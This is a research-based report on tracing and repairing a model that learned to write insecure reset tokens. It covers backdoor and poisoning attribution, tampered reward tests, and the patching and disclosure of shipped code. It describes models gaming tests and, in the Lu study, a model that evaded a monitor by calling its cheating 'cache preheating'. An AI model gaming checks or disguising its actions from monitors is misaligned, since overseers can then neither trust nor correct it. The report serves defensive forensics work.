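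*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses the model's internal state instead of its weights. For each training example, the method records the state at one layer just before the response begins, and the gradient of that state for the first word of the response. For Llama 2 7B, each record contains about 8,000 numbers. The method compares each record with the one for the bad output.

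The test used three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, trained on general data mixed with backdoor examples. At least 99.9% of the 100 examples that the method ranked highest were poisoned, compared with 9.8% for the best of six older methods. The test may have been easy, though, because the poisoned models showed the planted behaviour more than 99% of the time when the trigger was present. The training examples responsible may be harder to find when a model writes predictable tokens in 30% of reset features.

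In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) reduced the amount of computation by using only the last four blocks of a model and compressing the result. With a small model, they processed all 939,343 examples of a public training collection in about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors.

They also tried the method on models that had begun giving harmful answers to unrelated questions after training on insecure code. They compared the gradients of those answers with the gradients of 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 similar secure ones. In random pairs of one insecure and one secure program, the insecure program had the more similar gradient 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4% for a Qwen model, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

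A score of 86.5% is impressive for such a distant connection, but it wouldn't be enough to identify a poisoned file, since a typical one would rank below about 10,800 of 80,000 clean files. The link between a weak reset function and training files with weak tokens should be easier to detect than the link between insecure code and, say, malicious advice. However, Reddy and colleagues only propose using their method for forensics and haven't tested it for that purpose.

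### When the model wrote the bad code itself

If the tampered suite rewards predictable tokens, the insecure code exists only in attempts the model wrote during reinforcement learning, so the developer can search every file it collected and find nothing wrong.

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) studied this situation on a small scale. He trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word. Ten written examples introduced the association, and then reinforcement learning gave a bonus to some of the attempts that contained the right answer. He wanted to know whether anyone could later identify the rewarded attempts as the cause.

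In an earlier version of the experiment, retraining the model without the rewarded attempts reduced the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen attempts made no difference in any run.

Gradient methods were much less reliable. They seemed to find the rewarded attempts more than four times as often as chance, but ranking the training steps by gradient size, with no reference to the behaviour, did about as well. As in the reset-token example, a group of attempts with equal scores produces no gradient. The bonus made scores unequal, so a large gradient showed that training had happened in that step but not which attempt had taught the behaviour. Results for individual attempts changed from one run to the next, and sometimes when Nautiyal drew new attempts from the same saved model.

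The only kind of comparison that worked in all three runs used the gradient of the planted word alone, where it appeared in a real response, rather than that of the whole response. An investigator might therefore get better results by comparing only the line that creates the reset token instead of the entire reset feature.

The training logs also held hashes of the attempts instead of their text. A hash is a short code computed from a text, which can confirm that two texts are identical. Nobody can recover the original text from it, so Nautiyal had to study newly generated attempts. A developer who kept only hashes would have the same problem with the reset feature. Keeping the text needn't cost much. If an agent's attempt takes up 200 kilobytes, ten million attempts fit into two terabytes, about what one ordinary hard disk holds.

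#### A search that found the reward

At least one large developer has traced a harmless habit to a reward in this way. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%.

The first useful clue came from ordinary usage, where users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality received only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning attempts that mentioned goblins or gremlins with attempts at the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for sounding nerdy was higher for the attempts that mentioned the creatures.

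A developer could compare secure and insecure attempts at reset features in the same way. The main difficulty would be noticing the flaw in the first place. Users complained about the model's verbal habits and employees reported its mentions of goblins, but few people would notice that a reset token was predictable.

The habit also appeared in responses without the Nerdy personality, even though the reward applied only to that personality. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written examples. Developers sometimes reuse a model's own rewarded attempts as those examples. If they did so with the coding model, the insecure reset code would appear in a training file after all. CodeTracer might find that file, but investigators would still need to trace the code back to the test that had accepted it.

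OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause, and that model also tended to mention goblins. A developer who discovers weak reset tokens in one model's code should probably check the successor's code too before finishing the investigation.

### How to investigate a tampered test

Nobody seems to have published an investigation of this kind for insecure code, so the steps here are inferred from the research on rewards, the goblin case and ordinary debugging.

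The investigator would first find out when the habit appeared. If the developer saved 64 copies of the model during training, the investigator could ask the middle copy to write a few dozen reset features. If that copy rarely writes predictable tokens, the habit appeared later; otherwise it was already there. Repeating the test, halving the remaining range each time, would narrow the search to the interval between two consecutive copies after about six rounds, provided the rate of predictable tokens rose once and stayed high.

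The next job is to search the saved attempts from that interval for reset features and sort them by how they generate tokens. The investigator then groups them by environment, meaning a task together with the files and tests that the model works with during training. For each environment, the question is whether insecure attempts passed more often than secure ones. Invented results might look like this:

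| Environment | Secure attempts that passed | Insecure attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reset task | 88% | 90% |
| Reset task on a machine with an old version of Python | 30% | 90% |
| Reset task with a check that only predictable tokens pass | 0% | 90% |

The ordinary task gives the model almost no reason to prefer either kind of token, but the old version of Python unintentionally gives it one. Python has included the `secrets` module only since version 3.6, so any attempt that uses the module on an older version crashes. A big difference in pass rates between the two kinds therefore identifies an environment that may have taught the weakness, but the investigator still has to read the test and the error messages.

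Developers usually keep tests in a version-control system, which records every change. The investigator can take a reset feature known to be secure, run it against each old version of the test suite and find the first version that rejects it. If the training log recorded a hash of the tests, the investigator can confirm that the stored version is the one that ran during training. Without that hash, the investigator can't rule out that somebody swapped the tests during training and then put the originals back.

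The change record shows which account was used to make the change, when, and perhaps who reviewed it. If an outside supplier provided the environment, the record identifies a delivery, and perhaps only the supplier knows who wrote the test. The account doesn't prove who made the change, because somebody could have stolen the password. Establishing that the author meant harm also requires ruling out innocent causes.

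#### Retraining with and without the suspects

The strongest test would be to train a small model several times. One version would use all the environments, another would leave out the suspect ones, and a third would leave out the same number chosen at random. If predictable tokens become less common only in the version without the suspect environments, those environments helped cause the habit. A fourth version could keep the suspect tasks but correct their tests, which would separate the effect of the tests from that of the tasks.

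Each version would need more than one run, because a single pair of runs could easily show a large difference by chance alone. In Nautiyal's main experiment, three models with identical settings gave the planted answer 100%, 40% and 70% of the time.

A small model is also an imperfect substitute for the large one. If it never writes a predictable token, the tampered test can't reward one, and the experiment will show no effect even if the large model learned the habit from that test. A negative result is therefore weaker evidence than a positive one.

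Research on driving agents suggests an alternative that takes less compute. *D'BEAST* (2026) replays a fixed training log exactly except for one change, either leaving out a particular update or removing only the penalty for a logged event. A developer could try removing the reward for predictable tokens in the same way. But a language model trained with different rewards would soon have written different attempts from those in the log, so the replay would become less realistic the longer it ran.

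### Defective tests without an attacker

An investigator who examines thousands of environments will find many bad tests whether or not anyone tampered with them.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often tests accept wrong code, using 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A language model tried to write patches that would pass each task's tests without behaving like the correct fix. It succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and a stronger model succeeded on 57.8%. One of the wrong patches applied its encryption settings only for the exact file names in the test.

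The first version of the audit, from June 2026, had put the share at 28.6%. Rajan lowered it after finding that three of the tasks counted as exploitable could be passed only with the correct fix. In R2E-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents, two to four of the 16 sampled tasks accepted a wrong patch. Both samples are small, and the SWE-bench tasks came from only two projects.

Repairing the tests was harder than finding the defects. Rajan had one language model write new tests and a second model judge whether each would block the wrong patch. He was able to run 61 of the tests that the second model approved, and 30 of them didn't work, because 14 rejected the correct fix and 16 let the wrong patch through. A developer who finds a tampered test should therefore run the replacement on both secure and insecure code rather than ask a model whether it looks right.

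Defective tests had also let bad code into real training data. Rajan examined 873 attempted fixes from the data behind an open coding agent, all of which had passed their tests. AI reviewers judged 6.9% of them to be wrong, though no person checked those verdicts. One of these patches removed the check for an encrypted connection from a service that issues login credentials to other apps. Nobody suggests that an attacker was involved. The patch had passed its tests, so it became an example for the agent to imitate.

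These defects may do less damage than expected. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained the same small models twice on 250 short programming tasks, once with the original tests, about three per task, and once with about 105 extra tests per task. Zhang fixed the main predictions and analysis method before collecting the data. After 400 training steps, the model trained with the stricter tests was only 0.20 percentage points better on new tasks, and based on the analysis, a gap of more than about 0.75 points was unlikely.

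The weaker original tests did reward wrong code. Of the attempts that passed them but failed the extra tests, 47.6% were wrong, and most of the rest failed because of faults in the extra tests. But these false passes didn't become more common as training continued, and the untrained model already made most of the same mistakes.

The results are limited evidence about a deliberately tampered test, because Zhang measured correctness, not security, and used models with no more than 1.5 billion weights. Also, weak tests accept both right and wrong answers, whereas the tampered reset test fails every secure attempt.

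Zhang's method for finding weak tests takes little compute and could still help an investigator. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 attempts at each task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The counts predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward wrong code (the rank correlation was 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match in order). A developer could do the same but replace the extra tests with a check for predictable tokens.

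A defective test on its own is very weak evidence of tampering. Suppose a developer has 10,000 environments and 22.4% of them accept wrong code by accident, as in Rajan's first sample. If an attacker has tampered with five more, 2,245 environments are defective, and the chance that the attacker tampered with a given one is about 1 in 450.

Looking only for tests that reject secure code narrows the search, since most of the accidental defects in this example accept secure and insecure code alike. But tests can also reject good code by accident. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit in which at least 59.4% of 138 difficult SWE-bench tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had picked tasks that models often failed, so the rate for tests in general is probably lower. Still, a test that rejects secure tokens and was in use when the habit appeared could be rejecting them only because it runs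 on an old version of Python.

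## Removing the weakness from the model and from shipped code

Once a developer knows why its model writes predictable reset tokens, it can train a version that doesn't. This protects only future reset features. Those already running in shops, booking systems and message boards stay weak until somebody edits each copy, so the model and the shipped code need separate repairs.

### Repairing the model

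The quickest step is to withdraw the affected version and move users back to the previous one, as long as tests show that the previous one writes fewer weak tokens. A vendor that can't do without the new version could add a standing instruction to take tokens from a cryptographic generator, though this might not suppress a habit learned in training.

A lasting repair depends on the cause. If the weakness came from poisoned files, the developer has to delete them and retrain, because deleting a file does not change a model that has already learned from it. Gao and colleagues cut attack success to 3% or less by removing the files that CodeTracer had traced. They also found that the tool could still pick out the poisoned files among 8 million clean ones.

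If only the fine-tuning data was poisoned, as in their tests, the developer can go back to the model as it was before fine-tuning and repeat that fairly short stage. If the poisoned files were in the original training data, retraining from scratch would cost far more.

#### Correcting a tampered test

If a tampered test caused the weakness, the developer needs to replace the bad check with one that predictable tokens fail. If the developer only deletes it, the remaining tests will pass both predictable and unpredictable tokens, so training on them won't correct the model's habit of writing code that generates predictable ones. The fixed-seed test, which compares two tokens made from the same starting state, would work in most cases.

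Even with a good check, the correction may be slow. Suppose the model writes predictable tokens in 95% of its attempts. A group of eight attempts then has a 34% chance of including at least one secure one. In the other 66% of groups, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing about tokens. If the habit has reached 99%, only about 8% of groups include a secure attempt. The developer could avoid this by first fine-tuning the model on written examples of secure reset features, then switching to the corrected tests once secure attempts are common.

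Lu and colleagues repaired tests while training a model with 4 billion parameters. They wanted to prevent gaming, in which code passes the tests without doing the task, for example by reading the expected answers from a file. When a detector caught an attempt gaming the tests, the attempt kept its reward, but a larger model wrote a fix for the test environment. The fix took effect only if it left the task description unchanged, blocked the attempt that had exposed the loophole, and still accepted known good solutions. With these repairs, an average of 0.06% of attempts gamed the tests over 160 training steps, compared with 36.9% without them.

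Penalising a cheating attempt, instead of letting it keep its reward, can backfire. In another run, Lu and colleagues penalised attempts that a monitoring model flagged as suspicious. The trained model began to describe its cheating as routine engineering, such as "cache preheating", and the monitor's detection rate fell below 1%.

Late repairs worked much less well. Lu and colleagues switched the repairs on for a partly trained model that gamed 88.3% of its training attempts. The model stopped gaming the repaired tasks within two steps. But on separate tasks whose loopholes were still open, it gamed 85.7% of attempts at the end of the run, slightly more than a model trained with no repairs (83.0%).

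This is a bad sign for the reset token, although gaming a test and writing insecure code are different habits. A customer's project resembles the unrepaired tasks, because a predictable token works there and nothing rejects it. A developer with saved copies of the model may therefore do better to take one from before the habit appeared and train it with corrected tests. The detectors in this experiment probably wouldn't have found the tampered check, because a predictable token does exactly what that check requires.

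The developer then has to measure the emission rate again, using requests that were not used in the retraining. If 300 varied requests produce no predictable tokens, the true rate is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce at least one about 95% of the time. This test could easily miss a weakness that needs a rare trigger.

#### Old copies of the model

Many customers pin a model, tying their software to one dated version so that its behaviour doesn't change unexpectedly. They will keep getting weak reset features until they switch to another version or the vendor shuts theirs down.

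Nobody can shut down an openly downloadable model, because people keep copies on their own machines, and some will have fine-tuned the model and republished it under another name. In the earlier example, a model with a 30% emission rate wrote 100,000 reset features a year. If 10% of that work stayed on old copies, they would still produce 3,000 weak features a year before review.

### Why one update can't fix the shipped code

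If the weak reset function were part of a shared library, the library's maintainers could publish a corrected version. Automated tools would warn every project that lists the old version, and upgrading would replace the bad code.

The copies of the weakness that a model writes are part of each owner's source code. They may have different function names and sit in differently organised files, and they share no version number. There is often no record that a model wrote them, because developers remove signatures or combine commits.

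Earlier flaws suggest how long repair might take. Debian's weak keys and the ROCA flaw both came from shared software, so they should be easier to repair than the reset token. A file-server flaw that spread across GitHub by copying is more like it.

### Debian's predictable keys

In September 2006, the developers of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, changed their copy of the encryption library OpenSSL to stop warnings from a memory-checking tool. The change also removed almost all the unpredictable input to the library's random number generator. *When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) describes the consequences. Luciano Bello was the first to report the problem, in May 2008.

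The keys still varied mainly with the process ID, a number that the operating system gives each running program and that had 32,768 possible values. They also depended on the type of computer (three possibilities) and on how the software handled a file of saved random data (another three). That left 32,768 × 3 × 3 = 294,912 possible keys of each size. An attacker could generate them all in hours or days, find a server's public key in the list and use the matching private key to impersonate the server.

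Researchers could use the same list to find the affected servers. Yilek and colleagues tried to contact 59,100 web servers about once a day for nearly six months. Of the 51,838 that answered at least once, 751 had weak keys.

Installing the corrected OpenSSL did not replace those keys, so administrators also had to generate a new key and usually obtain a new certificate, which ties a key to a website's name. Of the servers that were vulnerable when the survey began, a few days after the announcement, 30% were still vulnerable almost six months later. Earlier studies of critical vulnerabilities had typically found a burst of patching, with half the remaining systems fixed every 10 to 20 days.

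In 24 cases, administrators replaced a certificate without fixing the weakness, because the certificate authority issued the new one for the same weak key. An agent could make a similar mistake by rewriting a reset feature but keeping the same generator. Another 22 servers had secure certificates when the survey began and later switched to weak ones, which is a good reason to scan more than once.

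A few weak keys lasted much longer. *Random number generation done wrong* (Heninger, 2017) cites a 2013 study that found them on 31,111 servers, or 0.34% of those using RSA keys for SSH, a system for remote login. *The Debian OpenSSL bug and other Public Private Keys* (Böck, 2024) reports that hundreds of email-signing setups still had them in early 2024, including some at Cisco, Oracle and GitHub.

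Reset tokens should be easier to deal with because they usually expire within hours or days. But an agent may have used the same helper function to create invitation links or access keys that never expire. Those stay predictable even after somebody fixes the code, so the owner has to replace them too.

### The ROCA flaw

In 2017, researchers found a flaw, now known as ROCA, in the software library that the chip maker Infineon supplied for generating RSA keys on its security chips. In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, the paper that gave the flaw its name, Nemec, Sys and colleagues traced it to 2012 or earlier and estimated that it affected at least tens of millions of devices, including identity cards, passports and login tokens.

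An RSA key is safe only if nobody can work out the two large prime numbers behind it. Infineon's library built each prime *p* in this form:

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

*mod M* means the remainder after dividing by *M*. *M* is the same for every key in a given range of sizes, so only *k* and *a* vary. In a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long, but *k* contributes only 37 unpredictable bits and *a* contributes 62, for a total of 99. Breaking a 2,048-bit key, the most common size, would take a single processor core at most 100 years. An attacker who split the work over 1,000 cores would need about five weeks.

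The same structure made the keys easy to recognise. The public part of an RSA key is the product of its two primes, and for these keys it always leaves a power of 65537 as the remainder when divided by *M*. An ordinary laptop can check this in microseconds, and a random 512-bit key has about a 1 in 2^154 chance of passing. The researchers could therefore identify affected keys without seeing the library's code or knowing which device had made them.

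A predictable reset token has no mark like this. To detect the weakness, an outsider would have to request several tokens from the website and try to calculate the next one, which is most of the work of an attack.

#### Estonia's identity cards

Estonians use their identity cards to log in to public services and sign documents. *Important information for ID-card users*, a notice from the Estonian bank LHV, says that researchers told the country's Information System Authority about the flaw on 30 August 2017. The flaw affected around 800,000 cards, held by more than half the population. Yet the authority's review, *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), calls this a negligible share of the flaw's global impact.

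On 3 November, Estonia suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards, blocking their electronic use. About five weeks later, the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) reported that around 330,000 of those cards (43%) had received an update, which cardholders could install from their own computers. In a later notice, *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed*, the authority said that most people who used their cards electronically had renewed their certificates and that it knew of no abuse.

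Estonia had advantages that a model vendor lacks. The state had issued every card, could suspend them all centrally and needed only one update. It could also identify the affected cards by their issue dates, which ran from October 2014 to 25 October 2017. A vendor can't suspend its customers' websites, but it could use dates in a similar way, treating every reset feature written between the bad version's release and its withdrawal as suspect.

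### One pattern across GitHub

*Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi, 2025) studied a few lines of code that developers had been copying for about 15 years. The code makes a simple file server with Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. It adds the file path a visitor requests to the path of the server's folder, without checking that the result is still inside that folder. If the folder is `/home/myapp` and the visitor requests `../../etc/passwd`, each `..` moves up one folder and the server returns a system file that lists user accounts. Security specialists call this path traversal.

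The oldest copy found was from 2010. People commented that it was vulnerable in 2012, 2014 and 2018, but others insisted that it was safe, in one case after testing it. Browsers normally remove the `..` before they send a request, so testing the code in a browser doesn't expose the problem, much as clicking a reset link reveals nothing about its token.

The researchers looked for copies by searching GitHub for a handful of characteristic terms, which appeared in 41,870 files. A static analysis tool flagged 8,397 of these. The researchers' software then tried to run and attack each flagged program in an isolated environment, and succeeded with 1,756. The true number must be higher, because when the researchers manually started 30 popular programs that the software couldn't run, nine turned out to be vulnerable.

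GPT-4 then wrote the patches, and 1,600 of them passed the automated checks, enough for about 91% of the vulnerable projects. Getting the owners to fix their code was much harder:

| How the owner received the full report | Projects | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privately (very popular projects) | 31 | 13 | 41.9% |
| Through a public pull request | 433 | 50 | 11.5% |
| Total | 464 | 63 | 13.6% |

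The 63 repaired projects are only 3.6% of the 1,756 known to be vulnerable. The researchers didn't notify most of the unpopular or abandoned projects. The difference between the first two rows doesn't show that private reports work better, because popular projects tend to have more active maintainers.

A few maintainers explained why they had closed a pull request. Some used the code only for development or testing, one no longer maintained the project, and two thought the report was spam. The researchers warn that a server used only for testing can still be attacked while it is running.

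This is useful evidence about AI-driven patching at scale, although GPT-4 is now an old model. A newer model could probably write some of the patches that GPT-4 couldn't, but that would make little difference to the total, because most of the vulnerable projects already had a working patch and lacked somebody to merge it.

The study also found that chatbots asked to write a file server produced code with the vulnerable pattern in 76 of 80 attempts, and in 56 of 80 when the request specified a secure server. Future models, including those of other companies, could learn the same mistake from weak reset features that remain in public code. Developers should therefore also filter their own training data with whatever rule finds the weak code on GitHub.

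### A response to the reset-token flaw

Suppose investigators have established that one version of a model wrote predictable reset tokens in 7,500 projects. They don't know which projects, and many are private.

The investigators would begin with a detection rule. They could search broadly for Python files that import `random` and mention password resets. Static analysis would then check whether a value from `random` ends up in a reset token, including through a helper function with a vague name such as `make_id`. GitHub's code search returns at most 1,000 results per query, so the investigators could keep adding less common words to divide the results into smaller sets, as Akhoundali and colleagues did.

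To confirm a match, the investigators would run a copy of the project on their own computer and apply the fixed-seed test. The test misses code that creates its own random number generator, so someone would have to read that code. The investigators shouldn't test live websites without the owners' permission, because predicting another user's token is an attack whatever the reason.

A GitHub search can't reach private code, so the vendor would have to warn its customers. If it has logs, it can identify those whose agents wrote reset features with the affected version. Otherwise, it can write to everyone who used that version. The warning should include the detection rule, because customers may have edited or moved the code since the agent wrote it. People who run downloaded copies of the model will probably hear about the problem only when it becomes public.

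#### Writing and checking the patches

The patch may be a single line that replaces a call to `random` with a call to `secrets`. A language model can adapt that line to each project, but it needs narrow instructions. When Akhoundali and colleagues simply asked chatbots to fix the path traversal flaw, the chatbots made unrelated edits and sometimes introduced new vulnerabilities. Two of the researchers then designed the fix themselves, and GPT-4 only had to adapt it to each program.

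Their software ran four checks on every patch. The patched program had to start and answer an ordinary request as it had before, and it had to resist the attack. Static analysis also had to find the new safeguard in the code. If a patch failed, GPT-4 could try again, up to 20 times.

For the reset feature, the checks should confirm that a new link works exactly once and expires on time. The fixed-seed test should no longer produce matching tokens. The patch also has to remove any test that requires reproducible tokens. The affected model shouldn't write or review the patch.

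After installing the patch, the owner should cancel any unused reset links. The owner should also look for past resets that customers say they never requested, because secure tokens won't lock out an attacker who has already changed a customer's password.

#### When to publish

Attackers can read public pull requests too, so Akhoundali and colleagues privately contacted projects with more than 200 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity). For less popular projects, they eventually settled on opening a public issue that asked for a private way to talk and gave no details of the flaw. If the flaw was still there after 30 days, they sent a public pull request with the fix.

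The researchers who found ROCA disclosed it in stages. Their research group's notice, CRoCS's *Public disclosure*, offered tools for checking keys and directed people to updates that major vendors had already released. The group withheld the details of the attack for another two weeks.

That approach wouldn't help much with the reset token, because the way to predict Python's ordinary random number generator is already public. Attackers lack only a list of targets, and they could use the detection rule to make one. Any tool the investigators publish to help owners find the flaw would also help attackers find it.

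Keeping quiet about the flaw is also risky, because someone else may find it and tell nobody. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) is a personal account by someone who noticed Debian's weak keys nearly a year before the announcement and didn't report them.

A rough calculation can help decide when to publish. If publication would prompt the owners of 30% of the 7,500 remaining projects to fix their code in time, and attackers would reach all the others, publishing at once would save 2,250 projects.

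The alternative is to send private reports first and publish a month later. Suppose the reports lead owners to fix 20% of the projects in that month, but there is a 5% chance each month that an attacker independently finds the pattern and attacks every vulnerable project before its owner acts. If no such attack happens, the reports save 1,500 projects and publication then saves 30% of the other 6,000, or 1,800. The expected number saved is 0.95 × 3,300 = 3,135, so waiting is worthwhile.

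By the third month, perhaps 5,700 projects are still vulnerable, and the reports lead to fixes in only 1% of them a month, or 57. Publishing now would save 1,710 projects. Waiting another month would save an expected 0.95 × (57 + 1,693), or about 1,660, so the investigators should publish. Waiting would still be slightly better if fewer than about 16% of owners would fix their code in time after hearing the news.

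If somebody planted the weakness, the case for publishing early is stronger, because at least one attacker has known about it from the start. Investigators should probably give owners a publication date in their first message. The response to the path traversal reports suggests that investigators who waited for most projects to install the patch might never publish.

### CVE numbers and reporting duties

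Debian's flaw (CVE-2008-0166) and ROCA (CVE-2017-15361) each received a single CVE number because each came from one piece of shared software. Akhoundali and colleagues obtained separate numbers for the first two projects in which they found the path traversal pattern. By that precedent, each product with a weak reset feature would need its own number, and thousands of small websites would probably never get one.

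It is less clear whether the model's tendency to write the flaw could have its own CVE number. The CVE Program's rules don't exclude AI products, but a CVE describes a vulnerability in a product, and an attacker who guesses a reset token breaks into the customer's website, not the model. A vendor could therefore argue that the website is the vulnerable product. Lovable made much the same argument when it disputed the CVE for apps built with its tool.

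A vulnerability number for the model would still give everyone one name for the problem and let companies check whether they run the affected version, but they couldn't use it to find out which of their reset features that version had written.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to tell the authorities when they learn that somebody is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

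A company that sells shop software with the weak reset feature would therefore have to report the flaw, but only once it had reliable evidence of an attack. The duty generally doesn't cover a shop that only runs its own website, or volunteers who publish open-source code without a commercial purpose. The model's vendor might not have to report either, since the exploited vulnerability is in its customers' products. The first reports go to a national cybersecurity team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, so other companies with the same reset code won't necessarily hear about the attack.
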